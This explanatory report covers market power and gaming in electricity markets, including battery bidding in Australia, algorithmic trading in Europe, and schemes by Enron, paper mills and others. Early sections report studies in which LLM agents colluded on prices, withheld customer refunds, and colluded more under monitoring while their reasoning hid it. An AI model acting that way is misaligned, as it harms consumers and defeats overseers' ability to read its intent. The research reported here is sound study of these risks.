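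*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied LLM sellers in a market where trades occur whenever a buyer's and a seller's offers match, much as in continuous intraday power trading. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers could still coordinate prices when they were also under urgent pressure.

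The owner's motives also affect how the goal is worded. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researcher Zoe Rahwan described experiments in which people could delegate a task to a machine. When they could give it a vague goal such as maximising profit, more than 80% engaged in some form of cheating, compared with 5% when they did the task themselves. A vague goal lets an owner benefit from misconduct without asking for it. A power company that tells its bidder only to maximise profit may benefit in the same way, whether or not it intends to.

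### Experiments with electricity

There appears to be no published test of a language model bidding for a real battery or power plant on a working grid. The electricity experiments so far use simulations and mostly measure how well the models trade.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates repeated auctions in which households trade power with each other. It compares a language model's bids with random bids and with those of a simple learning program that usually repeats its most successful price but sometimes tries another. The language model achieved more trade in the early rounds because it didn't need to experiment first. When the researchers changed the market, the learning program's performance dropped sharply, while the language model continued to trade successfully.

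This adaptability could weaken one obstacle to collusion from the previous section, where programs that had learned to cooperate stopped doing so with unfamiliar opponents. A language model might coordinate better with new rivals, although Lotfi and colleagues did not test this.

Language models may also need far less time. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents trained for the equivalent of almost a year of five-minute prices, whereas the 300 periods in the DeepSeek experiment would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The comparison favours the language model because demand in the experiment never changed and the model started near the competitive price. Even so, training time is clearly a much smaller obstacle for it.

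Wording also affected bids in the auction for grid access described in the second section. Li and colleagues had language models represent data centres competing for the right to draw power at specific locations. A bidder that considers only its profit in the next round should bid the minimum needed to take the lead, because any higher bid reduces its gain. Models told to maximise next-round profit came close to doing this, while those told to aim for the best final outcome bid higher in the early rounds to secure the locations they were targeting. Both aims are reasonable readings of "maximise profit", so an owner who uses only those words leaves the model to choose between them.

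### Whether the explanations are accurate

A language model's written reasoning looks like the record that someone investigating withholding would want. Soltes said the reasoning in the vending study was clear evidence that the misconduct was deliberate, and that some of it resembled what criminal law calls a guilty mind. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses such reasoning to classify intent. A second model reads an agent's reasoning from just before it emails a competitor, but not the email itself. The categories include deliberate deception, deliberate collusion, normal competition and confusion, so the second model can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

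This method works only if the reasoning reflects what produced the decision. The DeepSeek experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to push it towards competition or collusion, which moved the index from 0.01 to 0.78. When another copy of the model read the written reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion, its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven models also failed to detect the change.

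Because the researchers altered the model directly, its reasoning may have matched its behaviour less closely than usual. But they also found a smaller mismatch in the unaltered model. When its instructions included both a hint at collusion and a warning that its thoughts would be monitored, the model colluded more than with the hint alone, but its reasoning looked no more suspicious. An investigator could still use the reasoning as a lead, but would need to compare it with the bids. In the vending study, the unpaid refunds and agreed prices are evidence of misconduct even if the agents' explanations were inaccurate.

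### Whether the models were playing a game

Critics of the vending tests say the models may have treated them as games. Telling a model to do whatever it takes in an obviously artificial business could invite the kind of bluffing that people accept in a board game, and an honest person can bluff there without being likely to lie at work.

One reply is that players accept bluffing because everyone has agreed to the rules, but the vending instructions included no such agreement. Many people would refuse to cheat simulated customers even if they knew they would be judged only on their earnings. A model may also be unable to tell whether a business is real, so habits from simulations could carry over to real businesses.

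Evidence from real shops is inconclusive. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with written instructions to generate profits. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the agents in its own real-world tests regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. Models in the later simulations behaved in almost the opposite way, but the models in the real shops were older and less capable. A fairer comparison would give the same model the same instructions in a real shop and a simulated one.

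The DeepSeek paper argues that simple markets probably understate collusion rather than exaggerate it, because real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which help companies coordinate. This argument applies only partly to electricity, where changes in wind and transmission limits can hide a rival's price cut.

### From a shop to a power market

AI controllers in electricity could also have an open-ended profit aim and deal repeatedly with a few rivals, especially behind a full transmission line. However, much of the vending misconduct depended on free-form messages to customers, suppliers and competitors. A model that can only fill in ten price bands and their quantities cannot invent a refund policy or email a rival. It could still collude tacitly, since the collusion in the pricing experiments did not involve messages.

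An Australian auto-bidder has to give a reason when it rebids. A language model could easily write a specific and plausible reason for almost any rebid, including one it made to raise the price. An investigator would therefore still need the forecast saved before the bid.

Meters can show that a battery failed to deliver energy it sold, but this check doesn't catch withholding because withheld energy was never sold. The market's price cap and the battery's power limit would block offers that exceed them, but would not prevent economic withholding.

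Lawyers could review a model's instructions before a company uses them, but the DeepSeek results suggest they would also need to test the instructions on the specific model. Soltes suggests holding managers responsible for the actions of the agents they oversee, but acknowledges that constant supervision would remove much of the benefit of automation.

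## What data from working markets show

It is much harder to tell how software affects prices in a working market than in a simulated one. Researchers can rerun a simulation with different software and compare the prices, but each day in a working market happens only once, and its weather, fuel costs and equipment failures also affect prices. The most detailed data come from Australia, where the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) publishes every bid in the National Electricity Market (NEM). The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) analysed five years of these bids for its August 2026 performance report.

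### Why batteries bid so often

Owners in the NEM submitted 6.8 million offers, including rebids, in 2020 and 79 million in 2025. Rebids alone rose from 5.4 million to 73 million. New plants explain only a small part of this increase, because the number of generating units rose only from 295 to 420. The average number of offers per unit rose from about 23,000 a year to 189,000, or more than 500 a day.

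The AER found that batteries accounted for 64% of the increase in offers. Their rebids rose from 2.6 million to 49 million. Wind farms, solar farms and groups of small devices that trade together accounted for most of the rest. Offers from older plants, such as coal, gas and hydro, rose only from 3.1 million to 7.7 million, and most of that increase came when five-minute settlement began.

Batteries have good reasons to rebid often. Their opportunity cost changes with every new forecast, and both their software and their output can respond almost instantly. The most important factor in the number of rebids is that a battery sells frequency services as well as energy, and can often use the same megawatts for either. An auto-bidder that moves 30 MW from frequency services to energy has to change its offers in several markets at once.

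Frequency services received 68 million offers in 2025, compared with 12 million for energy. They earned only 0.1% of market revenue in New South Wales that year, so most of the growth in bidding was in markets that produced little revenue.

A rebid can lower an offer as easily as raise it, so the number of rebids is a poor measure of their effect on prices. The Australian Energy Regulator notes that frequent rebids can help the cheapest plants run as conditions change. But a rebid just before dispatch gives competitors less time to respond. The volume of rebids also makes enforcement harder. Reading the reasons for all of the 2025 rebids, at one second each, would take more than two years without a break.

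### Seven batteries in New South Wales

The AER compared seven large batteries in New South Wales in 2025 to find out whether ownership affects bidding. Two were standalone, meaning their owners had no other generating assets in the NEM. The other five belonged to portfolios in which batteries made up less than a quarter of the capacity.

The AER first measured how tight the market was in each five-minute interval, using surplus capacity and residual demand. Surplus capacity is the supply available to the region, including possible imports, minus the region's demand. The AER defines residual demand as demand minus wind and solar output, which differs from the residual demand in the markup formula. The tightest intervals were in the lowest tenth for surplus capacity and the highest tenth for residual demand, relative to data from 2021 to 2025.

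For coal and gas plants, the AER compared offers with estimated running costs. It had no such benchmark for batteries, so it measured how much of their capacity they offered below the market clearing price, which is the capacity they were willing to run. In the tightest intervals, when the region most needed supply, the standalone batteries offered 60% of their capacity below the clearing price, compared with 35% for the portfolio batteries.

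| Plants in New South Wales, tightest conditions of 2025 | Share of capacity at a high price | What counts as high |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone batteries | 40% | Not below the clearing price |
| Portfolio batteries | 65% | Not below the clearing price |
| Gas plants | 47% | More than 25% above estimated running cost |
| Black coal plants | 2.1% | More than $50 per MWh above estimated running cost |

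Other plants besides batteries also made high offers in tight conditions, although the figures for batteries aren't directly comparable with those for gas and coal. Some of the high offers from gas plants are innocent, because starting up is expensive and a short price spike may not cover the cost. The AER says that gas plants in a portfolio could also be withholding capacity to raise the price for the owner's other plants.

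The portfolio incentive could explain the gap between the two groups of batteries, but so could keeping batteries in reserve against plant failures. Suppose a company has a 500 MW gas plant and has sold 500 MW of futures at $80. If the plant fails while the spot price is $10,000, the company owes its buyers almost $5 million an hour, with no plant output to cover it. A charged 100 MW battery would earn back $1 million of that. The AER acknowledges that holding a battery for this purpose may make the market more efficient.

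An investigator could test this explanation by checking what happened when a plant in the same portfolio failed. If the battery was a reserve, its offer prices should have dropped soon afterwards. The owner's contracts would also help, because they show how much insurance the owner needed. In 2025 the AER used a compulsory order to collect contract data for the first time, but it doesn't use these data in its published comparison of batteries.

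### How much the comparison can show

Two standalone batteries are a very small group, and the published averages don't show how much their offers differed. If one had offered 80% of its capacity below the clearing price and the other 40%, their average would still be 60%, but ownership would explain much less.

The comparison also doesn't separate batteries by how long they can run. If the market stays tight for four hours, a two-hour battery can supply full power for only half of that time, whoever owns it, and a one-hour battery for only a quarter. Some batteries may also start a tight period without a full charge. Hildebrandt (2025), in *Department of Market Monitoring Update*, reported that some capacity in California was unavailable in critical hours for this reason.

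Waiting for a better price is a less convincing explanation at the peak itself. *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), by the Department of Market Monitoring at CAISO, California's grid operator, points out that a battery's opportunity cost within the day is higher in the run-up to the most expensive hours than during them. At 5 pm it may be worth saving a battery's energy to sell at 7 pm, but at 7 pm there may be no better hour left that day. The tightest intervals in New South Wales weren't necessarily the most expensive ones, so repeating the comparison for each day's most expensive hours would help.

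The AER saw similar differences in Victoria, but they were less evident in Queensland and South Australia. These mixed results are inconclusive because the gain from withholding depends on an owner's contracts and how much competition it faces, and both vary between regions.

The study also can't show the effect of using software. According to an article by the energy writer Declan Kelly (discussed below), every large battery in the NEM uses some kind of bidding platform. If so, both groups used one, and the study compares owners with different commercial interests.

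### Prices fell as batteries arrived

Battery capacity in the NEM rose from 2.2 GW at the start of 2025 to 6.1 GW at the end. Average prices were lower than in 2024 in every region, and the total value of energy sold fell by 18%, from $23.8 billion to $19.6 billion. That total was still 43% higher than in 2021, which the AER attributes to higher prices in the evening and overnight. Those prices were higher partly because coal prices remained well above their 2020 level.

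Batteries supplied only 0.7% of the electricity generated in 2025, but in Queensland they set the price 25.5% of the time between 4 pm and 9 pm, either by selling or by charging, up from about 1% in 2021. In Victoria, the share rose from 2% to 27%.

Several other figures suggest that batteries were competing with each other and with older plants:

- In early 2024, 80% of the capacity that batteries offered for charging was available only if someone paid them more than $100 per MWh to take the power. Two years later, this share had fallen to 46%.
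- Gas plants set lower prices in 2025 than in 2024, although gas cost about the same.
- The price of cap contracts fell by more than 40% in New South Wales and Queensland during 2025.
- Frequency services cost less than in any year since 2016, despite the expensive interconnector outage in South Australia.

The fall in the cost of frequency services is especially relevant to automated bidding, because these services received most of the new bids. If frequent rebidding alone led to high prices, they would be most likely to appear in these services.

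It is harder to say how much batteries contributed to the fall in energy prices. New wind and solar farms also opened, and prices exceeded $5,000 less often. The AER gives batteries much of the credit for the improvement in the second half of the year, but it doesn't estimate what prices would have been without them.

Falling prices also don't rule out withholding. Suppose owners with other plants add 1,000 MW of batteries to a region and offer 35% of this capacity below the clearing price when supply is tight. If each extra 100 MW lowers the price by $30 per MWh, as in the earlier battery example, the price falls by $105. If the owners had offered 60%, as the standalone batteries did, it would have fallen by $180. Consumers pay less than before the batteries arrived, but $75 per MWh more than if the owners had offered 60%.

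The AER concludes overall that its analysis doesn't indicate sustained market power across the NEM. The word "sustained" matters because the law tolerates temporary market power. In the same report, the AER says that market conditions don't appear to fully explain some portfolio behaviour, which may be an exercise of market power. Both findings can be true because an owner can raise prices on a few evenings without controlling the market for the rest of the year.

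### The coal rebids of 2024

The clearest recent case in the NEM is from early May to early August 2024, when, according to the AER, coal plants' commercial rebids drove high prices. Commercial rebids are those made for business reasons rather than because of a technical problem. In New South Wales, prices in early May breached the cumulative price threshold, a limit on the sum of spot prices over seven days. This triggered a temporary price cap from 8 to 15 May.

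The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) says the Mount Piper and Bayswater power stations contributed to the high prices in that quarter. Commercial rebidding at Bayswater also raised the average price the station set in the last quarter of 2025. The AER concludes that coal plants can exercise temporary market power in particular conditions.

The episode shows that the number of rebids is a poor guide to their effect on prices. Coal, gas and hydro plants together submitted fewer energy bids in 2025 than in 2021, while battery bids multiplied. A large coal plant can move hundreds of megawatts to a higher price with a single rebid, whereas a battery may rebid hundreds of times a day and barely affect the price. The AER doesn't say whether traders or software wrote the coal rebids, but the result would have been the same for consumers either way.

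Yearly averages can also hide short episodes of bidding that raises prices. In 2025, coal plants in New South Wales offered only 2.1% of their capacity at a high markup in the tightest conditions, which suggests strong competition, but Bayswater rebid in a way that raised prices later that year. A comparison of average battery offers could miss similar episodes.

### Automated trading in Europe

European data mostly measure how much trading is automated, with little on how automation affects prices. *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published by ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators, gives figures for EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges. Citing the Financial Times, it reports that the share of volume traded through automated systems rose from 44% in 2020 to 70% in 2024.

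Much of this software works in continuous intraday trading. EPEX SPOT (2025) reported that in 2024 it expanded its intraday system to handle an average of more than 11 million orders a day. Continuous intraday volume in Germany, its largest such market, grew by 19.5% that year.

ACER also measures the ratio of orders to trades, counting every submission, change and cancellation as an order. A trader who places an order, changes its price eight times and then sells has a ratio of nine to one. In continuous intraday electricity markets, the ratio rose fairly steadily between 2016 and 2025.

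A high ratio may mean that software is adjusting its orders as the wind forecast changes, or that a trader is flooding the exchange with orders it doesn't intend to fulfil, to mislead or slow down its rivals. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

Regulators also do not fully know who uses the software. EU law now requires companies to report algorithmic trading, but only 671 of the 21,169 companies in ACER's register (about 3%) had done so. ACER's analysts, by contrast, see extensive use in the market. Underreporting may not explain the whole gap, because a few large traders can account for most of the volume. From October 2027, ACER will receive a code that identifies the algorithm behind each reported trade, which should make the algorithms' behaviour easier to study.

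In July 2024, the Dutch regulator, ACM, published a study of how traders use algorithms, focusing on trades for delivery within 48 hours. It interviewed traders and trading platforms and surveyed a larger group. Most of the algorithms followed rules and used settings chosen by traders, though more advanced, self-learning ones were slowly becoming more common. These findings are some reason to be cautious about applying the simulations of learning agents to real markets, but the study is now more than two years old.

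The companies told ACM that algorithms helped markets find efficient prices and made it easier to buy and sell at short notice. Some also mentioned price swings and market manipulation as risks. All said they had internal procedures and set limits for their algorithms in advance, but ACM didn't check whether these worked or whether the companies followed them. In December 2025, ACM reported that traders were reducing the risks of algorithmic trading but still had improvements to make.

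ACM also found a growing number of companies that trade only by algorithm and own no power plants. These companies have no generation to withhold, but they can still mislead other traders or take part in a "robot battle", ACM's term for two algorithms reacting to each other in ways that may send false signals about supply and demand. The 70% figure for EPEX includes any automated trade, so it doesn't measure how many power plants or batteries have profit-maximising controllers.

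### Battery bidding in California and Texas

California has far more batteries than Australia. Capacity on CAISO's system grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW in December 2024, according to its *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). But outsiders can't easily compare owners there, because CAISO removes the names of plants from the bids it publishes (ESS News, *Gridmatic study shows big gap in grid-scale battery performance in California*, 2026).

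A study of 30 storage systems suggests that many Californian battery operators bid less cleverly than people assume in the debate about algorithms. Gridmatic, which did the analysis, found that many operators set their offers and then left them largely unchanged, according to Energy-Storage.news' *California batteries missing out on revenue due to suboptimal bidding strategies*. It estimates that better bidding could have earned the 30 systems another $98 million. Gridmatic sells forecasting and battery optimisation, so it has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

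If Gridmatic is right about unchanging offers, they may help explain why offers from Californian batteries were so far above the day-ahead price in 2024. An operator that sets a high price and leaves it there will miss many good opportunities to sell, and its battery will look as if it is withholding. Better software would then increase supply. But an owner with other plants could also use the software to work out when withholding is profitable, so the net effect would depend on who owned the batteries.

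In the Texas market, run by the grid operator ERCOT, batteries have made frequency and reserve services, known there as ancillary services, much less profitable, as they have in Australia. pv magazine USA's *Battery energy storage revenues for ancillary services fall nearly 90% in ERCOT* (2025) attributes the fall to the rapid growth of batteries, which reached 11 GW by mid-2025. The market's independent monitor, Potomac Economics, also found that storage and solar power had helped reduce the cost of these services in 2024, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT ESRs, Solar Production Lessen AS Costs*.

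Energy prices in Texas did not fall in the same way. Potomac Economics' *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (2026) puts the total price of electricity slightly higher than in 2024, mostly because natural gas cost more. But the market relied less on its more expensive plants, and the extra payments it makes when supplies run short were unusually low. This fits the view that batteries add competition at critical times, though it doesn't show how any particular owner bid. ERCOT names the plants in its published data, so researchers could repeat the New South Wales comparison there with many more batteries.

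### The case that the fears are overdone

Declan Kelly, in Currently Speaking's *Bidding algorithms*, argues that the Australian debate has focused on hypothetical harm and neglected a large benefit. When the National Electricity Market began, an owner needed a team of traders to compete, which was expensive for a small company. Bidding software lets a small company run a battery without a trading team, which helps break up a market that a few large generators have long dominated.

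The AER's data support this argument. The largest companies' share of output fell in the mainland regions in 2025, and the new batteries had more diverse owners. If auto-bidders make standalone batteries viable, they support the kind of battery that offered the most capacity when conditions were tight in New South Wales. Rules that made the software much more expensive could therefore leave more of the market to owners of large portfolios.

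Kelly also thinks tacit collusion is very unlikely in the NEM, and perhaps impossible. Even an owner that leaves most decisions to software can impose its own strategy and limits. Batteries also serve different purposes. Some support a retailer's portfolio, some work under long-term contracts and others provide services to the network. If most batteries did follow the same strategy, one could profit by selling when the others withheld power.

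The two groups of batteries compared in New South Wales bid quite differently, which fits the point about different purposes. But this is an argument only against collusion, and the owner of a large portfolio can gain from withholding without its rivals' cooperation.

Kelly adds that software suppliers have little reason to build a colluding algorithm, because collusion is illegal and would bring their customers only marginal gains. That is a good reason to doubt that suppliers would deliberately build in collusion, but it applies less well to the outcomes in simulations, where programs reached high prices although nobody had designed them to. It also doesn't fully address a risk the AER describes, in which competing owners use the same supplier's software and the software treats their combined capacity as a single block. The AER gives no example of this from the NEM.

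Kelly finally argues that the NEM has too many participants and is too complex for collusion to emerge. This is convincing for an ordinary afternoon, when hundreds of plants can compete across several regions, but less convincing for a still evening in a region behind a full transmission line, when only a few companies may be able to supply more power. Kelly supports further research but wants regulators to understand how owners use the software before restricting it.

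### Evidence from German petrol stations

The closest thing to causal evidence comes from outside electricity. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent adjustments and faster reactions to rivals.

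Simply comparing stations with and without the software could be misleading, because a station might adopt it when its margins were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from that of other stations of the same brand. A decision at the brand's headquarters affects many stations at once and is less likely to depend on conditions around any one of them.

Margins rose at stations that had competitors nearby but not at those without any. In areas with two stations, they rose only if both had adopted the software. The paper's earlier 2020 version put that increase at 28% and found that it took about a year to appear.

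If the software had only helped stations understand their customers better, a station without competitors should have gained too. The increase therefore seems to come from weaker competition. The delay suggests that the programs, or the people who adjusted them, gradually learned that price cuts weren't profitable. The study can't show what happened inside the software, and it may have misclassified some stations because it infers from their behaviour which ones adopted it.

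Petrol markets differ from electricity markets in ways that make coordination easier. German petrol stations must report price changes almost immediately, and the prices are public, so a program can detect a rival's price cut within minutes. In the NEM, competitors' bids become public only after the trading day. A petrol station posts one price for each fuel, while a battery's offer has ten steps, and the best offer changes with the weather, the battery's charge and the state of the power lines. The study is most relevant to places and hours in which two or three electricity suppliers compete repeatedly.

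Researchers could try a similar method in the NEM, using sudden jumps in rebidding to estimate when an owner adopted an auto-bidder. This wouldn't work for most large batteries, because they have probably used bidding software since they opened and so have no earlier period for comparison. Coal, gas and hydro plants that switched from human traders would be better candidates, as would batteries that changed from one supplier's software to another's.

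## Reselling power and exploiting settlement rules

Withholding makes money by changing the price, but a company can also profit from the settlement rules, which turn schedules, meter readings and prices into payments. Some of this income pays for a useful service, while some exists only because a rule misprices power at a particular time or place. A controller that maximises profit has no reason to treat the two differently.

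### When buying low and selling high helps

The battery in the second section bought 200 MWh at $20 per MWh and later sold 170 MWh at $120, for a margin of $16,400 before wear. If each price equals the marginal cost of the plant that set it, cheap plants spent an extra $4,000 to charge the battery and expensive plants saved $20,400 when it discharged, so the whole system also saved $16,400. The battery's controller needs no instruction to help the grid, because it does so by trading on the price difference.

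Reselling power saves fuel only if the price difference reflects a difference in cost. If it comes from a price cap, or from a single price across an area where a power line is full, the reseller can earn the same margin without saving any fuel.

### Large consumers that sell their power back

A factory with a fixed-price contract can use its power or resell it. Suppose it pays f per MWh, can resell at a spot price of p, and earns v from each MWh it uses, after costs other than power. Using the power earns v − f and reselling it earns p − f, so the factory makes more by reselling whenever p is higher than v. The contract price doesn't affect this choice because the factory pays it either way, but a lower contract price increases its profit.

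Aluminium smelters in the US Northwest faced this choice in 2000 and 2001, when drought and the California power crisis pushed spot prices to several hundred dollars per MWh. The smelters bought power at about $23 per MWh from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the output of the region's dams. A tonne of aluminium took roughly 15 MWh to make and sold for about $1,550, so a smelter earned little more than $100 per MWh before paying for raw materials and wages. At a spot price of $300, it could make $277 per MWh by reselling power and at most about $80 by producing metal. Managers at Kaiser Aluminum and other companies shut their smelters and sold the power. By the summer of 2001, almost all aluminium production in the region had stopped.

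The closures freed a lot of electricity during a severe shortage, and the smelters' shareholders gained. Many workers lost their jobs, though some companies kept paying wages for a time. Bonneville had sold the power cheaply partly to support those jobs. It was also buying expensive power for its other customers and raised its wholesale rates in October 2001, so households in the region paid part of the cost.

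Bitcoin miners in Texas resell power with much less disruption, because their computers can stop and restart quickly. Riot Platforms' *Riot Produces 333 Bitcoin While Realizing Expanded Benefits of Power Strategy* (2023) explains that the company's long-term contracts let it sell power back at spot prices. *Riot Platforms Report August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023) lists estimated credits of $24.2 million from these sales in August 2023, up from $6.0 million in July. Riot received another $7.4 million from demand response programmes, which pay consumers to cut their use or stand ready to do so.

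Riot mined 333 bitcoins in August 2023, worth about $9.5 million at its average selling price, less than a third of the value of its credits. It mined 77 fewer bitcoins than in July, a drop worth about $2.2 million, while its credits rose by almost $24 million. Riot cut its power use by more than 95% at times of peak demand, according to The Block's *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August* (2023).

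Riot Platforms' *Riot Produces 362 Bitcoin in September 2023 While Continuing to Execute Power* (2023) identifies the buyer of the returned power as the company's own electricity supplier. If Riot returns 100 MW for an hour at a spot price of $2,000, it receives $200,000, and the supplier can resell the power for the same amount. The supplier gave up the high price when it signed the contract, so the resale itself costs it nothing. Other buyers pay the spot price regardless of who receives it, and that price is probably a little lower than if Riot had kept mining. Consumers do pay for demand response credits, because the grid operator recovers the cost from suppliers, who pass it on.

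Whether Texans get good value also depends on what Riot's shutdowns are compared with. They relieve the grid compared with a mine that never stops, but if there were no mine, peak demand would be just as low and demand at other times would be lower.

A consumer that has bought 500 MW in advance and uses 100 MW is effectively a seller of 400 MW, so the earlier reasoning about withholding applies to it. A very large consumer could raise the price by keeping some of its machines running and so selling less power.

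AI data centres have a weaker incentive to resell power than bitcoin miners do. Suppose a computer rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.25 kW, including cooling. One megawatt then supports 800 computers, which earn $1,600 an hour, so reselling pays only when the spot price is above $1,600 per MWh. A miner that earns $100 of bitcoin per MWh would stop mining to resell power far more often. Interrupting a customer's work could also breach the data centre's contract.

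Data centres have instead started to offer flexibility in return for payments or a faster grid connection. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with two US utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce or postpone machine-learning work when the grid is under strain. Other customers gain if this lets a utility put off building a power plant, but lose if the utility pays for reductions that would have happened anyway. In January 2026, Riot leased part of its Rockdale mining site to the chipmaker AMD for a data centre, so some grid capacity that served a very flexible consumer will serve one with stronger reasons to keep running.

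People chose the strategy in all these cases. Managers closed the smelters, and Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, described the company's resale of power as a deliberate strategy. Software may decide when individual machines stop, but the opportunity to profit from stopping them came from contracts that people negotiated.

### Buying under a price cap and selling above it

During the California crisis, traders at the energy company Enron found several ways to profit from the state's market rules. Enron's lawyers described them in December 2000 in memos that US regulators published in 2002.

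The simplest strategy was to buy power in California, where a cap held the price at $250 per MWh, and export it to neighbouring states without a cap. The lawyers gave the example of a day when the price outside California reached $1,200 per MWh. On 100 MW, that is a profit of $95,000 an hour. The export also left California with 100 MW less power during a shortage.

In a scheme called "Ricochet", Enron bought power in California, sent it to a company in another state for a small fee, then repurchased it and sold it to California's grid operator as an import. In an emergency, the operator could pay more than the price cap for imports. If Enron bought 100 MW at $250, paid a fee of $5 and sold the power back at $750, it would earn $49,500 an hour. No extra plant had to run, and California would get back the same power at three times the price.

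California's utilities paid these prices but couldn't pass them on, because the state had frozen most retail rates. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and customers covered much of the cost in later years. Drought, expensive gas and a lack of new plants also drove up prices, so Enron's schemes explain only part of the crisis. People designed those schemes, and the former head of Enron's western trading desk pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in 2002.

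### Raising normal consumption to be paid for cutting it

A utility that pays customers to use less has to estimate what they would otherwise have used. This estimate is the baseline, and nobody can check it directly, because a meter records only what a customer actually used. In a simple programme, the payment for an hour is:

payment = r × (B − x)

Here r is the rate per MWh, B the baseline and x the customer's actual consumption. The baseline is often an average of the same hour on recent days. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) points out that customers may then deliberately use too much electricity to earn a larger rebate later.

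If the baseline averages N days, using one extra MWh in a given hour on one of those days raises the baseline for that hour by 1/N MWh. If the utility then pays r per MWh for reductions in that hour on M later days, the customer gains r × M/N. With a ten-day average, four paid reductions and a rate of $500 per MWh, one wasted MWh brings in $200, so wasting it is profitable if it costs less than $200.

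Two paper mills in Maine, Rumford and Lincoln, used their own generators to inflate their baselines in 2007 and 2008, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. In a simplified example, a mill normally generates 20 MW itself and takes 10 MW from the grid. While the grid operator is setting the mill's baseline, the mill switches off its generator and takes 30 MW from the grid. It then restarts the generator, goes back to taking 10 MW, and claims a 20 MW reduction.

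Suppose the baseline period covers eight hours on each of five days, and grid power costs the mill $50 per MWh more than its own, so the mill spends an extra $40,000. At a payment of $70 per MWh, it then receives $1,400 an hour for operating as it normally does, and recovers the extra cost in 29 hours. The programme updated the baseline using only days when the mill had sold no reduction. By offering a reduction every day at a price low enough for the operator to accept, a mill could keep the inflated baseline for months.

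New England's electricity customers paid for the fictitious reductions. In 2013 Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million. FERC ordered Lincoln, which contested the case, to pay $5 million and return about $379,000. FERC also pursued an energy consultant who had advised the mills, so people planned this scheme too.

A battery could inflate its baseline more easily than a mill could, because it can charge during the baseline hours and use the energy later. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (2019) considers the incentive to do this for batteries run by controllers that forecast and optimise.

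### Overloading a line to be paid for relieving it

Many European countries have one day-ahead price for the whole country, even when the grid can't carry all the power that companies trade. The grid operator then corrects the schedules by redispatch, which means getting plants on one side of a full line to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more. *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* (2020), by Lion Hirth, Ingmar Schlecht and colleagues, analyses the strategy that results when the operator does this through a market and companies anticipate it, known as increase-decrease gaming, or "inc-dec".

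Suppose the national price is €60 per MWh and the line from north to south is exactly full. A northern plant that costs €70 per MWh to run shouldn't operate. A southern plant that costs €60 to run supplies the last 100 MW, and no redispatch is needed.

The northern plant's owner expects the operator to let northern plants buy back their scheduled output for €30 if the line is overloaded. The owner therefore offers 100 MW day-ahead at a low price and replaces the southern plant in the schedule. It sells this output for €6,000. The schedule now overloads the line, so the owner pays the operator €3,000 to be released from producing. It keeps the other €3,000 without burning any fuel.

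Because the operator still needs 100 MW in the south, the southern plant asks for €90 and receives €9,000. The operator gets €3,000 from the northern plant, so restoring the original schedule costs it a net €6,000. Each plant gains €3,000, and electricity users cover the operator's cost through network charges.

The southern plant could also have withheld its power from the day-ahead market to sell it for more in redispatch. This resembles ordinary withholding, but Hirth and Schlecht show that inc-dec doesn't require market power. A plant too small to affect any price can still profit if it can predict which lines will be full.

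Flexible consumers can do the same by planning to use power where the grid is already overloaded. van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements*, model a Dutch company that charges a fleet of electric cars. An honest version of the company buys power at the lowest day-ahead cost. The version that games the system also counts its income from redispatch:

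minimise the sum over all hours of (price × planned charging − redispatch payment × charging that the operator cancels)

The second term is the only change to the objective. Nothing in the formula refers to congestion or manipulation, but the cheapest plan may now be to schedule charging in an hour when the network will be overloaded. The model requires the company's plan to be physically possible for its cars, because the network operator could easily detect an impossible one. In the model, the company and the network operator have complete information about each other, so van der Holst and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what gaming could achieve.

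Enron's traders used a version they called "Death Star", which didn't require a power plant. Enron scheduled power against the direction of congestion in California and collected a payment for relieving it, then scheduled the same power back to its starting point over lines outside the grid operator's control. The two schedules cancelled out, so the congested line carried as much power as before.

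### Payments that guarantee a plant's costs

Some plants take hours to start and can't run below a minimum output. Grid operators therefore guarantee that a plant they schedule won't lose money, and cover any shortfall in its market income with a make-whole payment. This encourages owners to offer plants that the grid needs, but it can also let them profit from running a plant at a loss in the market.

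Suppose a gas plant costs $4,000 an hour to run at minimum output, and its power sells for $3,000. The owner should leave it off. But if the rules let the owner register up to twice the true cost, the owner can register $8,000. If the grid operator then schedules the plant, it tops up the owner's income to $8,000, and the owner makes $4,000 an hour on a plant that should be idle.

JPMorgan's energy traders found ways to meet that condition between 2010 and 2012. FERC described 12 bidding strategies in California and the Midwest, some with offers as low as −$30 per MWh. The low offers made the plants appear cheap, so the operator's program scheduled them and they collected inflated make-whole payments.

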